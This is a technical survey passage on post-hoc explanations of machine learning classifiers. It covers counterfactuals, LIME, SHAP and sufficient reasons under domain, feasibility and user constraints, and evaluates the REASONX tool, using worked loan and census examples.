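# Background knowledge and common-sense constraints in post-hoc explanations of machine learning models

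## What post-hoc explanations assume about their inputs

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, for example loan applications into approved and rejected. Each input is a list of values, one for each feature, such as age, income or occupation. Developers usually train a classifier on past cases, and the resulting rule can contain thousands or millions of numbers, far more than anyone can follow. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's decision, produced after training and without changing the model. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) write that the affected person might want an explanation to understand the decision, to contest it, or to learn what to change to get a better one next time.

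Many explanation methods run the model on altered inputs and record how the output changes. They usually build those inputs as if the features were independent, so any value of one feature may appear with any value of another. But in reality some combinations and changes are impossible. For example, a husband cannot be unmarried, and a person cannot get younger. A method without this information can base its explanation on a person who cannot exist, or recommend a change that nobody can make.

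The missing information is called background knowledge, which is anything relevant to a decision that the model and the explanation method do not already take into account. *Reason to explain* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2023) includes both natural laws and a customer's personal circumstances, provided they can be formalised. Two common forms are logical rules and linear constraints, which are equations or inequalities between a weighted sum of features and a constant.

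### Three kinds of explanation

A hypothetical bank uses a model with two features, yearly income and loan size, both in euros. The model computes a score by subtracting the loan from half the income, and it approves applications that score at least 15,000. An applicant who earns 40,000 and asks for 12,000 scores 20,000 − 12,000 = 8,000, which is 7,000 too low, so the model rejects the application.

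A feature attribution gives each feature a score for its contribution to the decision. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, one of the two dominant methods. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies nearest the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. A simple model that stands in for another is called a surrogate model, and its fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two agree.

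*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value from game theory. To score a feature, SHAP measures how much the model's expected output changes when that feature's value becomes known. It repeats this for every set of other features that might already be known and takes a weighted average. For a linear model with independent features, the score is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average. If the bank's average applicant earns 50,000 and asks for 8,000, the average score is 17,000. The rejected applicant's income then contributes 0.5 × (40,000 − 50,000) = −5,000, and the loan contributes −(12,000 − 8,000) = −4,000. Together they account for the 9,000 points by which this applicant falls below the average score.

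*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) describes a sufficient reason as a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. Logicians also call this an abductive explanation. For the rejected applicant, income alone is not sufficient, because someone with the same income could have borrowed 5,000. The loan amount alone is not sufficient either, because someone earning 54,000 could have borrowed 12,000. The only sufficient reason is the income and loan amount together.

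A counterfactual example is an altered input that receives a different decision, such as the same applicant with a loan of 5,000. A contrastive explanation is similar but names only a minimal set of features whose values could be changed to alter the decision. In the bank's case, the loan alone is one such explanation and the income alone is another.

### Finding the nearest counterfactual

There are endless altered applications that the bank would approve, most of them of no interest. Wachter and colleagues therefore look for one that is as close as possible to the original, and write the search as an optimisation problem, which in simplified notation reads:

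$$\min_{c}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\; d(x, c) + \lambda\,\bigl(f(c) - t\bigr)^2$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $c$ is the counterfactual, $f$ is the trained model with its weights held fixed, and $t$ is the output the person wanted. The squared term penalizes missing the desired output, $d(x, c)$ penalizes distance from the original input, and $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two penalties. In practice, one solves for $c$, raises $\lambda$, and repeats until the output is close enough to $t$. Since the search can get stuck in a poor solution, Wachter and colleagues start it several times from random points and keep either the best result or several alternatives.

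The distance $d$ needs a choice. Their suggestion is to add up the absolute changes in all the features, dividing each by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of a value from the median:

$$d(x, c) = \sum_{k} \frac{|x_k - c_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

Minimizing the sum of absolute changes tends to alter only a few features, which makes the result easier to read. The division keeps features with large numerical scales from dominating the sum.

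In the loan example, if distance is the total change in euros, the nearest counterfactual is a loan of 5,000 at the same income. Cutting the loan by one euro raises the score by one point, while an extra euro of income raises it by only half a point, so making up 7,000 points takes a smaller change to the loan than to income. Dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation can reverse this result. If that deviation were 10,000 for income and 2,500 for loans, cutting the loan by 7,000 would give a distance of 2.8, while raising income by 14,000 would give only 1.4, and the nearest counterfactual would be an income of 54,000 with the same loan. The answer changes even though the applicant hasn't, because the weights reflect how much other people's incomes and loans vary, which is a poor guide to what this applicant can do or needs.

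### A space where everything is allowed

The optimisation problem has no term that excludes an impossible $c$. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their counterfactuals make "naive assumptions" about independence between variables, and their first experiment shows the effect. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and entrance exam score, then computed what would have to change for each of five students to get an average prediction. The data code race as 0 or 1, but the counterfactuals computed with plain squared distance gave the students races of 0.3, 0.9, −0.3, −0.4 and −1.0.

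The fix for that was to force race to 0, then to 1, and keep the closer of the two solutions. But with race held constant, the search changed the grades more, giving two students GPAs of −1.6 and 8.4. Rescaling the distance brought the grades back to normal by penalizing large changes in GPA, but it still allowed negative values. For a second model, which predicts diabetes risk, they limited each variable to its range in the training data. Such limits apply to one feature at a time, so they cannot rule out a combination of two ordinary values that never occur together.

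Attribution methods can also give a model impossible inputs. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with conditional expectations, which would respect dependence between features. For example, given that someone is a husband, the expected marital status is married. But they assume that features are independent to simplify estimating those expectations, and this remains the default. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) applies Kernel SHAP and LIME to a census dataset and describes the inputs they generate. Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP for arbitrary models, combines the feature values of the person being explained with values from other people's rows, so it can pair "husband" from one person with "never married" from another. LIME changes features independently. If occupation is stored as one-hot columns, with one column of zeros and ones per occupation, LIME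 produces people with two occupations or none. Occupation takes 15 such columns in this dataset, so only 15 of the 32,768 possible combinations of zeros and ones describe someone with exactly one occupation.

A user can set LIME to treat occupation as a single feature, so that it draws one whole occupation at a time. Patel calls this a mitigation rather than a solution, because LIME still draws the occupation independently of the person's age, education and all other features.

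Explanations that rely on impossible people are a problem because the model was not trained on such people. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a model's behaviour on inputs far from the real data as extrapolation, and an attribution based on it may reveal little about how the model treats real cases. Two models could give the same output for every person who could exist and still get different explanations, because their outputs differ for impossible people. Slack and colleagues, whose work Patel cites, exploited a biased model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to make its LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless. An alternative is to draw the missing values from their distribution given the known ones, but *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes that the explanation then inherits any errors in the estimate of that distribution.

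A sufficient reason is a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction for all values of the other features, including values that cannot occur with the fixed ones. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, observe that the usual definition implicitly treats features as independent. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a classifier with one feature for an animal's order and another for wings, where the input space includes elephants with wings. If the classifier predicts flight from wings, "it is an elephant" cannot be a sufficient reason for predicting that an animal does not fly, because the winged elephant is a counterexample.

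The bank example shows the same thing. Suppose the bank accepts no applications for less than 10,000 euros. An income of 40,000 is then enough to determine the decision, because even the smallest loan leaves a score of only 10,000. A method that still treats a 5,000-euro application as possible will include the loan in the explanation, making it longer than necessary.

### Three kinds of constraint

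A domain constraint specifies which inputs can exist. For example, a husband must be married, and each person must have exactly one occupation in the one-hot columns. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2021) gives another example, two drugs that doctors never prescribe together. Without such constraints, an explanation can depend on an impossible input.

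A feasibility constraint states which changes to an input are possible. Checking one requires both the original input and the altered one. For example, an altered input with an age of 40 is infeasible if the person is already 45, because age cannot fall. An explanation that ignores the constraint can propose an impossible change even when the altered input describes an ordinary person. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a PhD student from the Middle East who is refused a US visa. Similar students from other countries may well have received one, so a counterfactual with a different birthplace is realistic, but the student cannot act on it. The survey also separates features that never change, such as birthplace, from those that change only as a result of something else, such as a credit score after regular debt payments. Time can also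 be an obstacle, and *FCx* (2026) mentions advice to obtain a degree within two months.

The third kind, a user requirement, is something the person wants held fixed or bounded, such as a loan of at least 10,000 euros. A smaller loan is possible, and the applicant could ask for it, but advice to do so is useless because the loan would not pay for what they need. *Logic Programming for XAI* (State, 2021) gives an example that fails in two of these ways. An unemployed 45-year-old asks for 10,000 euros and learns that the loan would be approved for someone aged 40 or under who wanted at most 5,000.

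Adding the requirement to the example of the invented bank changes the answer. The loan must now be at least 10,000 euros, so the applicant can cut it by only 2,000, which leaves the score 5,000 points short. Each extra euro of income adds half a point, so income must rise by 10,000 to make up the difference. The smallest change is now to a loan of 10,000 and an income of 50,000, a total change of 12,000 euros compared with 7,000 before. Keeping the original loan would require 14,000 more income, which is a larger change.

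This is recourse, meaning a change the person can make that reverses an unfavourable decision, only if the applicant can obtain the extra income. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) argue for asking people beforehand which features they can change, instead of assuming that everyone can change their income or loan amount. Their experiments show that hard limits on what can change can substantially reduce validity, the share of cases in which a method finds an input that changes the decision. For the bank's applicant, no solution exists if income is fixed at 40,000 and the loan must be at least 10,000. I would not count that against the constraints, because the unconstrained method succeeded only by proposing a loan the applicant could not use.

 

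A constraint solver is a program that searches for values that meet every constraint in a list. A satisfiability check determines whether any such values exist. Integer programming finds the values that minimize a given function, with some variables restricted to whole numbers, such as the zeros and ones in an occupation column. In *REASONX*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) note that researchers solve the counterfactual problem by reducing it to one of these two problems, and describe extra constraints as a way to add background knowledge.

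### When ignoring the constraints is reasonable

State and colleagues concede in their 2023 paper that ignoring background knowledge is "not necessarily wrong", because it depends on the purpose of the explanation. The law school experiment supports this. For two of the five students, both black, the counterfactual combined a higher exam score with being white. This is useless as advice, but it shows that the model's prediction for those students depends on race, which a rule against changing race would have hidden. Similarly, in a fictional credit dialogue by State and colleagues, a suggestion to be ten years older leads the applicant to suspect age bias. However, Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

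Wachter and colleagues also defend treating features as independent. People can use counterfactuals to find mistakes in their records, and a clerk's typing error in one field need not affect the others. They add that an accurate causal model of how age, body mass and number of pregnancies affect one another is hard to build and harder to explain to a lay audience. Assuming independence may also make explanations clearer. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, a 2026 study, compared several versions of Shapley values, and analysts rated the version that treats every absent feature as independent the clearest, although it strays furthest from realistic inputs.

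State bases the choice of constraints on how the explanation will be used. Someone who wants to debug a model or look for bias needs no constraints, or only limits on the range of each feature. Someone who wants advice always needs the constraints that describe the real world, and any others depend on the person asking.

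## REASONX: querying a decision tree under linear constraints

The right constraints depend on the user, so REASONX ("reason to explain") lets people add constraints one at a time and withdraw them later. State and colleagues present the tool from the user's perspective in *Reason to explain*. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2023) describe its underlying solver in *Declarative Reasoning on Explanations Using Constraint Logic Programming*. Their 2026 manuscript adds the full theory and the first measurements.

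REASONX works on decision trees. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether income is at most 60,000 euros. Each answer leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds a class and a confidence, the estimated probability that the class is right. The tests are linear constraints, so the path from the first test to a leaf is a list of constraints that must all hold. The user's background knowledge is also expressed as linear constraints, so one solver can handle both. REASONX stores each path as a fact in Prolog, a logic programming language, and uses a version of Prolog with a built-in solver for linear constraints.

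The tree can be the bank's own model. Small trees are easy to read, but in a large one it is hard to see what would change a decision. If the bank uses a more opaque model, such as a neural network, the user trains a tree to imitate it, either on all inputs (a global surrogate) or only near one applicant (a local surrogate).

### The operators on a one-split tree

State and colleagues explain their query language with a tree that has a single test, $x_1 + x_2 < 5$. Inputs that pass the test belong to class 0 and all others to class 1, with confidence 1 in both cases. F, the person whose classification needs explaining, has $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 2$ and is therefore in class 0. The counterfactual, CE, must be in class 1, and the user also wants it to have the same $x_1$ as F.

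The `inst` operator takes a person, a tree, a class and a minimum confidence. It collects every path to that class with at least that confidence and writes the tests in terms of that person's features. This tree has one path per class, so `inst` gives $F.x_1 + F.x_2 < 5$ for the applicant and $CE.x_1 + CE.x_2 \ge 5$ for the counterfactual. The user's constraints, written $\{U\}$, are $F.x_1 = 2$, $F.x_2 = 2$ and $CE.x_1 = F.x_1$.

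Next, `cross` takes one item from each of these sets and joins them, in every possible combination. A tree with three paths to class 0 and four to class 1 would give twelve combinations, but here there is only one. The `sat` operator then discards every combination that no values can satisfy. The single combination survives and simplifies to

$$F.x_1 = 2,\quad F.x_2 = 2,\quad CE.x_1 = 2,\quad CE.x_2 \ge 3.$$

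Projection, written $\pi$, reduces an answer to the features the user wants to see, while keeping whatever the other features implied about them. Projecting onto CE leaves $CE.x_1 = 2$ and $CE.x_2 \ge 3$. This describes all the counterfactuals that keep $x_1$, where most methods would return one or a few of them. The whole query, with $T$ for the tree and a minimum confidence of 0.95, is

$$\pi_{CE}\bigl(sat(cross(inst(F, T, 0, 0.95),\; inst(CE, T, 1, 0.95),\; \{U\}))\bigr).$$

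A user who wants only the nearest counterfactual adds `inf`, which minimises a linear function, usually a distance. If the distance is the total absolute change, the minimum is 1, reached at $CE.x_1 = 2$ and $CE.x_2 = 3$. The remaining operator, `relax`, replaces a strict inequality such as $x < b$ with $x \le b - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number. Minimisation sometimes needs this because there is no largest number below $b$.

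Every operator returns a set of constraints, so the result of one query can be used as input to another. The operators can also combine two trees, which is useful when a bank retrains its model and wants to know whether its old advice still holds. State and colleagues tried this on the Adult Income dataset, which contains census records labelled by whether each person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. They split the data in half, trained a tree on each half and looked for the nearest counterfactual for a 61-year-old man whom both trees classed as a lower earner. He needed a capital gain of 5,095.51 under the first tree and 5,119.01 under the second. If the second tree were the retrained model, a gain of 5,100 would have met the earlier advice but still left him classed as a lower earner. A query over both trees returned only gains that satisfied both.

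### Writing background knowledge as constraints

The following examples show how to write common kinds of background knowledge. The minimum loan example comes from the dialogue described below, and the others follow examples from State and colleagues.

| Background knowledge | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Birthplace cannot change | CE.birthplace = F.birthplace |
| Age can only increase | CE.age ≥ F.age |
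| Age lies between 0 and 120 | 0 ≤ CE.age ≤ 120 |
| Capital loss must be at least 500 higher | CE.capitalloss ≥ F.capitalloss + 500 |
| Euro and dollar amounts must match (assumed rate) | CE.€ = 1.16 · CE.$ |
| The loan must be at least 10,000 euros | CE.loan ≥ 10000 |

The currency example illustrates features that change only as a result of something else. The equation keeps the two amounts consistent but does not specify which one determines the other. The user also has to know the exact relationship beforehand, which is easy for an exchange rate but much harder for a credit score.

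REASONX adds some constraints automatically, based on each feature's type. If occupation is one-hot encoded, each of its columns must be 0 or 1, and the columns must sum to 1. This rules out people with two occupations or none, which LIME can produce. Zero-one columns also make many domain constraints linear. "A husband is married" becomes *husband ≤ married*, which fails only when the husband column is 1 and the married column is 0. If doctors never prescribe two drugs together, the constraint is that the drugs' columns sum to at most 1. The user has to supply such rules, because REASONX does not find them in the data.

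### The nearest example and partly specified applicants

Wachter and colleagues' formula penalizes a counterfactual for missing the desired output. REASONX does not need this penalty because `inst` already guarantees the class, so it minimizes only the distance. REASONX divides each numerical feature by its range, so a move across the full range counts as 1, as does a change of category. The user can choose to measure distance as the sum of these changes ($L_1$) or as the largest single change ($L_\infty$).

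Absolute values are not linear, so the solver cannot use them directly. The standard fix is to introduce an extra variable $t_i$ for each feature and minimise the sum of these variables under two constraints:

$$CE.x_i - F.x_i \le t_i, \qquad F.x_i - CE.x_i \le t_i.$$

One of the two left-hand sides is the absolute change and the other is its negative. Minimisation lowers $t_i$ until it equals the larger of the two, the absolute change.

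Most explanation methods need a value for every feature of the applicant. REASONX represents an applicant as a set of constraints, so the user can leave some features open. Suppose the user gives only $F.x_1 = 2$ for the one-split tree. An applicant in class 0 must then have $F.x_2 < 3$, and the counterfactuals are the same as before, with $CE.x_1 = 2$ and $CE.x_2 \ge 3$. The answer now applies to everyone in class 0 with that value of $x_1$.

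Finding the nearest counterfactual is harder for a group like this. Since $F.x_2$ can get arbitrarily close to 3 without reaching it, the distance to a counterfactual can approach 0 but never equal it. The `inf` operator would require a distance of exactly 0, which contradicts the other constraints, so the query would have no answer. With `relax`, $F.x_2$ can be at most $3 - \varepsilon$, and the solution is $F.x_2 = 3 - \varepsilon$ with $CE.x_2 = 3$. (These two values are swapped in the manuscript.) The result describes the group member closest to the boundary, and the others may be much further from it.

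State and colleagues also use the Adult data as a stand-in for credit decisions, treating a predicted income above $50,000 as an approval. Their tree rejects a 19-year-old applicant. REASONX finds two sets of conditions under which the tree would approve with at least 80% confidence. The first is a capital gain above 5,119 and at most 5,316.5, and the second is a capital gain above 7,055.5 and an age over 20. Fixing the applicant's age rules out the second option. The nearest counterfactual is then a capital gain of 5,119.01 with everything else unchanged. The required gain stays the same if the user replaces the age of 19 with "at most 19", so it applies to younger applicants too.

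In this case the conditions are more useful than the nearest counterfactual, because an applicant who hears "5,119.01" will probably take it as a minimum, even though a gain of 6,000 meets neither set of conditions.

### How a constraint can hide what a model does

State and colleagues illustrate REASONX with an invented conversation between the tool and a rejected loan applicant. REASONX has no natural-language interface, so they translated the queries and answers into everyday sentences.

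The applicant first asks for the rule behind the rejection, which is that their income is below 60,000 euros a year and they are still paying off a car lease. They then ask for two ways to get the loan with as little change as possible, adding that they need at least 10,000 euros. The options are to pay off the lease or to be 45 years old instead of 35.

The applicant finds the advice about age strange and wants to learn what it implies about the model. They keep the rest of their profile and the 10,000-euro minimum but change the age from 35 to "35 or less", so that the query also covers younger applicants who are otherwise like them. The model rejects all of them. The applicant then asks for the smallest change that would reverse this, and the answer is an age above 35. They conclude that the model may be biased on age and that this is worth investigating. The invented numbers are slightly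 inconsistent, because if any age above 35 is enough, the smallest change is less than ten years.

Someone who only wanted practical advice could reasonably have fixed age from the start. The only option left would have been to pay off the lease, and the answer would not have pointed to age. The weaker rule that age can only increase would have kept the suspicious option here, but it can hide a bias in the other direction. For State's 45-year-old applicant, it would remove the part of the answer about being 40 or under, and that part suggests a bias against older applicants.

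A constraint that improves the advice can therefore conceal how the model works, so users need to be able to remove it. In REASONX, constraints accumulate until the user retracts them. The person affected benefits only if they have this control. If a bank applied its own constraints and showed applicants only the resulting answers, they could not tell what it had left out.

Users can also look for bias with constraints. In 2026 State and colleagues fixed every feature except one or two of age, sex and race, and checked whether any counterfactual remained. If one does, changing the sensitive features alone reverses the decision, which they treat as prima facie evidence of discrimination. They tested 1,000 people from the Adult data, using a tree with at most five tests per path. Changing only age reversed the prediction for 9.5% of people, changing only sex for 12.0%, and changing only race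 for none.

They repeated the test with XGBoost, a more accurate model that combines many trees, using a surrogate tree with at most three tests per path. The figures were 5.1% for age, 6.9% for sex and 13.2% when both could change. Since 13.2% is more than the sum of the other two, some predictions must have changed only when age and sex changed at once, which a test of one feature at a time would miss. But the results depend on the surrogate. With up to five tests per path, the figure for age and sex together fell to 10.1%, although the XGBoost model was the same. The test also ignores proxies, which are features that carry information about a sensitive one.

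### When the constraints leave no answer

A constraint can also remove every counterfactual. State and colleagues show this with an artificial dataset that has two features. The person to explain has a feature 1 of 1,100 and a feature 2 of 661, and the tree puts them in class 0. With a minimum confidence of 80%, there are two regions where the tree predicts class 1:

- feature 1 is at most 1,043.5 and feature 2 is at most −55.5;
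- feature 1 is above 466 and at most 1,004, and feature 2 is above −55.5.

If feature 2 has to stay at 661, counterfactuals still exist where feature 1 is above 466 and up to 1,004. If feature 1 has to stay at 1,100, REASONX prints "No answer" because that value is too high for both regions.

The user then retracts that constraint and requires the two features to be equal. REASONX now returns two counterfactuals, because it minimises the distance from the original separately for each leaf. One has both features at −55.5 and a distance of 0.89, and the other has both at 1,004 and a distance of 0.18. The user can choose between them, but has to compare the distances to find the nearest.

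When the tree is the model itself, "No answer" means that no input satisfies all the constraints with the required confidence. A person who learns that they cannot get the loan under their own conditions can stop trying or reconsider the conditions. But the message does not identify the constraint responsible, so a user who has set several may have to retract them one by one to find it. The same message appears when the confidence threshold is too high, or when a surrogate disagrees with the original model about the applicant's current class.

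### The 2026 evaluation

State and colleagues tested REASONX on five income and credit datasets, with 100 test cases from each. They limited the trees to three tests per path and used them in all three ways, with the surrogates imitating XGBoost. In the table below, "answered" is the share of cases for which REASONX found at least one set of conditions for a different decision.

| Dataset | Tree is the model: answered | Global surrogate: fidelity | Global surrogate: answered | Local surrogate: fidelity | Local surrogate: answered |
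|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 82% | 92.1% | 93% | 94.6% | 100% |
| South German Credit | 76% | 76.7% | 77% | 95.2% | 65% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 95% | 98.3% | 99% | 87.4% | 100% |
| Default of Credit Card Clients | 74% | 92.1% | 92% | 99.4% | 96% |
| Australian Credit Approval | 83% | 90.5% | 90% | 99.1% | 80% |

Most failures with a global surrogate occur when it assigns the applicant a different class from XGBoost. The query includes XGBoost's class, so no path in the surrogate matches. The share of queries answered is therefore close to the surrogate's fidelity. When the tree is itself the model, the query includes the true class, so the share is close to the tree's accuracy.

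With a local surrogate, REASONX can fail even when fidelity is high. State and colleagues train the local tree on artificial inputs near the applicant, and if XGBoost gives all of these the same class, the tree contains no path to any other class. Their procedure also varies only the continuous features. In South German Credit, 17 of the 20 features are ordinal (their values are ordered categories), so the local explanations could change only three. This is in effect a feasibility constraint that no user requested, and it may be one reason why the share of answers for that dataset was only 65%.

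State and colleagues produced all these results without user constraints, so the table shows how often REASONX works as a general explanation tool, but not whether background knowledge improves its explanations. In another experiment, on the Adult data, they fixed zero, one or two randomly chosen features. Fixing more features produced fewer, longer sets of conditions and hardly changed the running time. This measures how constraints affect the search, and randomly chosen features are not background knowledge. The evidence that background knowledge improves explanations consists of demonstrations like the ones above, which State and colleagues describe as constructed.

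The manuscript also compares REASONX with DiCE, a 2020 method that searches for several counterfactuals at once. Both explained XGBoost's predictions on the Adult data, REASONX through a global surrogate. Without constraints, REASONX's nearest counterfactual was on average 0.065 from the original with the shallowest surrogate, while DiCE's was 0.821 away at its best setting. With race and sex fixed, the distances were 0.067 and 0.532. DiCE found a counterfactual for everyone and REASONX for 96%. REASONX was also faster in most settings, typically taking a fraction of a second.

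The difference in distance is large, but the comparison is not entirely fair. REASONX measures the distance to a point where the surrogate changes its decision, and the comparison does not include how often XGBoost also changes its decision there. A nearby counterfactual is of little use to an applicant if the bank's actual model would still reject them.

Anchors, a 2018 method by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, explains a decision with a short rule that leads to the same prediction with high probability. When State and colleagues required 95% confidence, the rules from Anchors had a precision of 93.0% and covered 17.4% of inputs. With the shallowest surrogate, the rules from REASONX had a precision of 97.9% and covered 69.4%. But Anchors returned a rule for every case, while REASONX returned one for only 70%. The REASONX averages leave out the cases where the surrogate was wrong or unsure,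 which are probably harder to explain. State and colleagues do not claim that REASONX outperforms methods built for a single kind of explanation.

### Limits of the tree and the solver

A surrogate with 92.1% fidelity disagrees with the original model on about 8 of every 100 inputs. These errors matter most for the nearest counterfactuals, which lie right at the surrogate's boundary. If that boundary is slightly misplaced, they can fall on the wrong side of the original model's boundary. REASONX can check a single counterfactual by running the original model on it. To check a region, it draws 10,000 points from the region by default and reports the share that the original model assigns to the desired class.

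The check on regions has two weaknesses. It works only if every continuous feature has an upper and a lower bound and every other feature is fixed; otherwise REASONX reports the fidelity as not available. It also draws points uniformly from the region, ignoring how features depend on one another in real data. The user's constraints exclude only the impossible combinations that the user thought of, so the sample can still contain combinations that no real person has. State and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate may differ from the fidelity on real cases.

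Some background knowledge is not linear. For example, a year's interest is the loan multiplied by the interest rate, and if both can change, no linear constraint can express the relationship exactly. Body mass index, which is weight divided by the square of height, is also non-linear. REASONX is also limited to tabular data. State and colleagues consider extending it to non-linear constraints. They also consider text and images, but regard that extension as far from simple.

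A subtler limit concerns features that take whole-number values, including all categories. When REASONX minimises a distance, the solver returns only one best combination of these values per leaf, because there could be exponentially many. The answer is correct but may be incomplete. The manuscript illustrates this by minimising $z$ where $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1 and

$$x - y \le z, \qquad y - x \le z.$$

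At the minimum, $z$ is the difference between $x$ and $y$, which is 0 whenever they are equal. The solver returns $x = y = z = 0$ and misses $x = y = 1$. The manuscript gives $z = 1$ for this missed solution, which is a slip, because $x = y = 1$ also gives $z = 0$. For an applicant, two changes of occupation could be equally close and lead to the same leaf, but REASONX would return only one. If that one is impractical, the user has to exclude it and run the query again.

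The rules that explain the original decision can also be longer than necessary, because they list every test on the applicant's path. An anonymous reviewer for the Neurosymbolic AI Journal pointed out that some of the listed features may be irrelevant to the decision. A sufficient reason would leave them out. State and colleagues reply that an applicant can have several sufficient reasons, that these are generally hard to compute, and that a minimal explanation might no longer be minimal once the user adds another constraint. They also note that sufficient reasons are not defined for partly specified applicants, whose missing values could lead to different decisions.

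### Revising a query

In a conversation like the one about the loan, the user changes the constraints several times, and REASONX solves each new query from scratch. *UGCE* (Fragkathoulas and Pitoura, 2025) proposes reusing candidate counterfactuals from earlier queries. It uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates and improves it over many rounds. The algorithm scores candidates by whether they change the decision, how close they are to the original and how few features they alter, then combines and randomly modifies the better ones. When the user changes a constraint, UGCE repairs the candidates that violate the new version and continues the search from there.

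UGCE accepts fewer kinds of constraint than REASONX. A UGCE user can fix a feature, limit it to a range, or allow it only to increase or only to decrease, but cannot set a constraint that relates two features.

Fragkathoulas and Pitoura compared the incremental version with one that restarts after every change, on five datasets. The incremental version was faster on all of them but found fewer counterfactuals. On the Adult data, it processed 2,049 people in 2.67 minutes instead of 4.17, but found a counterfactual for 79.55% of them instead of 99.56%. On a larger, more recent version of that dataset, the share fell from 99.99% to 57.35%. Fragkathoulas and Pitoura attribute the drop to candidates that get stuck near old solutions after the constraints change.

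For a single applicant, the incremental version's speed gain seems too small to justify its failures. It took about 0.08 seconds per person on the Adult data, compared with about 0.12 for the restarting version, a difference nobody would notice in a conversation. But for about a fifth of the people in that data, it missed a counterfactual that the restarting version found. UGCE is a random search, so a counterfactual may still exist when it finds none. An applicant could wrongly conclude that their conditions are impossible to meet and give up. REASONX's "No answer" is more reliable, at least for the tree it works on. Reuse makes more sense when each search is slow, which could eventually be true of REASONX, since its running time grows roughly exponentially with the depth of the tree.

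No published study has tested REASONX with users. State and colleagues have named user studies as future work since 2023, and Fragkathoulas and Pitoura simulated the constraint changes in their experiments. Users currently have to write constraints in Python, and State and colleagues assume that users are developers. The applicant in the dialogue noticed strange advice, suspected the model and knew which constraint to loosen, but nobody knows how many real applicants would do the same.

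## Sufficient reasons when some inputs cannot occur

REASONX explains a decision by listing every test on the applicant's path through the tree, including any that made no difference. A sufficient reason leaves those out. Most research on sufficient reasons covers classifiers with two classes and features that are either 0 or 1. Such a classifier is a Boolean function $F$ that approves input $x$ if $F(x) = 1$ and rejects it if $F(x) = 0$.

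A literal states the value of one feature, so $X_1$ means that the first feature is 1 and $\lnot X_1$ means that it is 0. Literals joined by "and" ($\land$) form a term. A term is an implicant of $F$ if $F$ approves every input that satisfies it, and a prime implicant if removing any literal would make this false. A sufficient reason for an approval is a prime implicant that the approved input satisfies. Sufficient reasons for a rejection are defined the same way, with the outputs 0 and 1 of $F$ swapped.

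The definition extends to features with any number of values. If $F$ gives input $v$ the class $c$, a sufficient reason is a set $S$ of features for which

$$\forall x:\ \bigl(x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in S\bigr) \Rightarrow F(x) = c,$$

and which would lose this property if it lost any feature. A contrastive explanation is a set $S$, minimal in the same sense, for which

$$\exists x:\ \bigl(x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \notin S\bigr) \ \text{and}\ F(x) \neq c.$$

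In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, Marques-Silva describes the first as an answer to "Why?" and the second as an answer to "Why not?".

A sufficient reason must share a feature with every contrastive explanation, because otherwise someone could reverse the decision without changing the features that supposedly guarantee it. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, state that the sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets that overlap every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. This result is called hitting-set duality, because a set that overlaps every member of a collection is a hitting set. In the bank example, a change to income alone or to the loan alone can reverse the rejection, so the only sufficient reason is the set containing both features.

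### Leaving impossible inputs undefined

These definitions cover every combination of values, including impossible ones. Gorji and Rubin (2022), in *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints*, replace the classifier $F$ with a partial function $F_C$, which equals $F$ on the set $C$ of inputs that satisfy the domain constraint and is undefined elsewhere. A term is an implicant of $F_C$ if every input that satisfies it is either approved or outside $C$. The sufficient reasons are again the prime implicants that the input satisfies.

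Their smallest example is a classifier that approves an input when its two features are equal. The constraint is that $X_1$ implies $X_2$, which rules out one of the four inputs.

| Input $(X_1, X_2)$ | Can it occur? | Output of $F$ | Output of $F_C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | yes | approved | approved |
| (0, 0) | yes | approved | approved |
| (0, 1) | yes | rejected | rejected |
| (1, 0) | no | rejected | undefined |

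Without the constraint, the only sufficient reason for approving (1, 1) is $X_1 \land X_2$. $X_1$ alone is not enough, because $F$ rejects (1, 0). The constraint rules out (1, 0), so $X_1$ becomes a sufficient reason by itself. $X_2$ is still not enough, because $F$ rejects (0, 1), which is possible. Similarly, the reason for approving (0, 0) shrinks from $\lnot X_1 \land \lnot X_2$ to $\lnot X_2$.

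The reduction can be much larger. If a classifier approves only inputs whose $n$ features are all 1, and $X_1 = 1$ implies that all the others are 1, the sufficient reason for an approval shrinks from $n$ literals to one.

Gorji and Rubin also require that classifiers have the same reasons if they agree on all possible inputs. $F_C$ guarantees this, whereas LIME and SHAP can explain two such classifiers differently.

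In a larger example, a company uses a classifier to decide which computer science graduates to invite to interviews. The inputs are whether a graduate took logic (L), knowledge representation (K), probability (P) and artificial intelligence (A). The university has three rules: students must take P or L, A requires P, and K requires A or L. These rules allow 9 of the 16 combinations of courses, and 5 of those 9 lead to an invitation.

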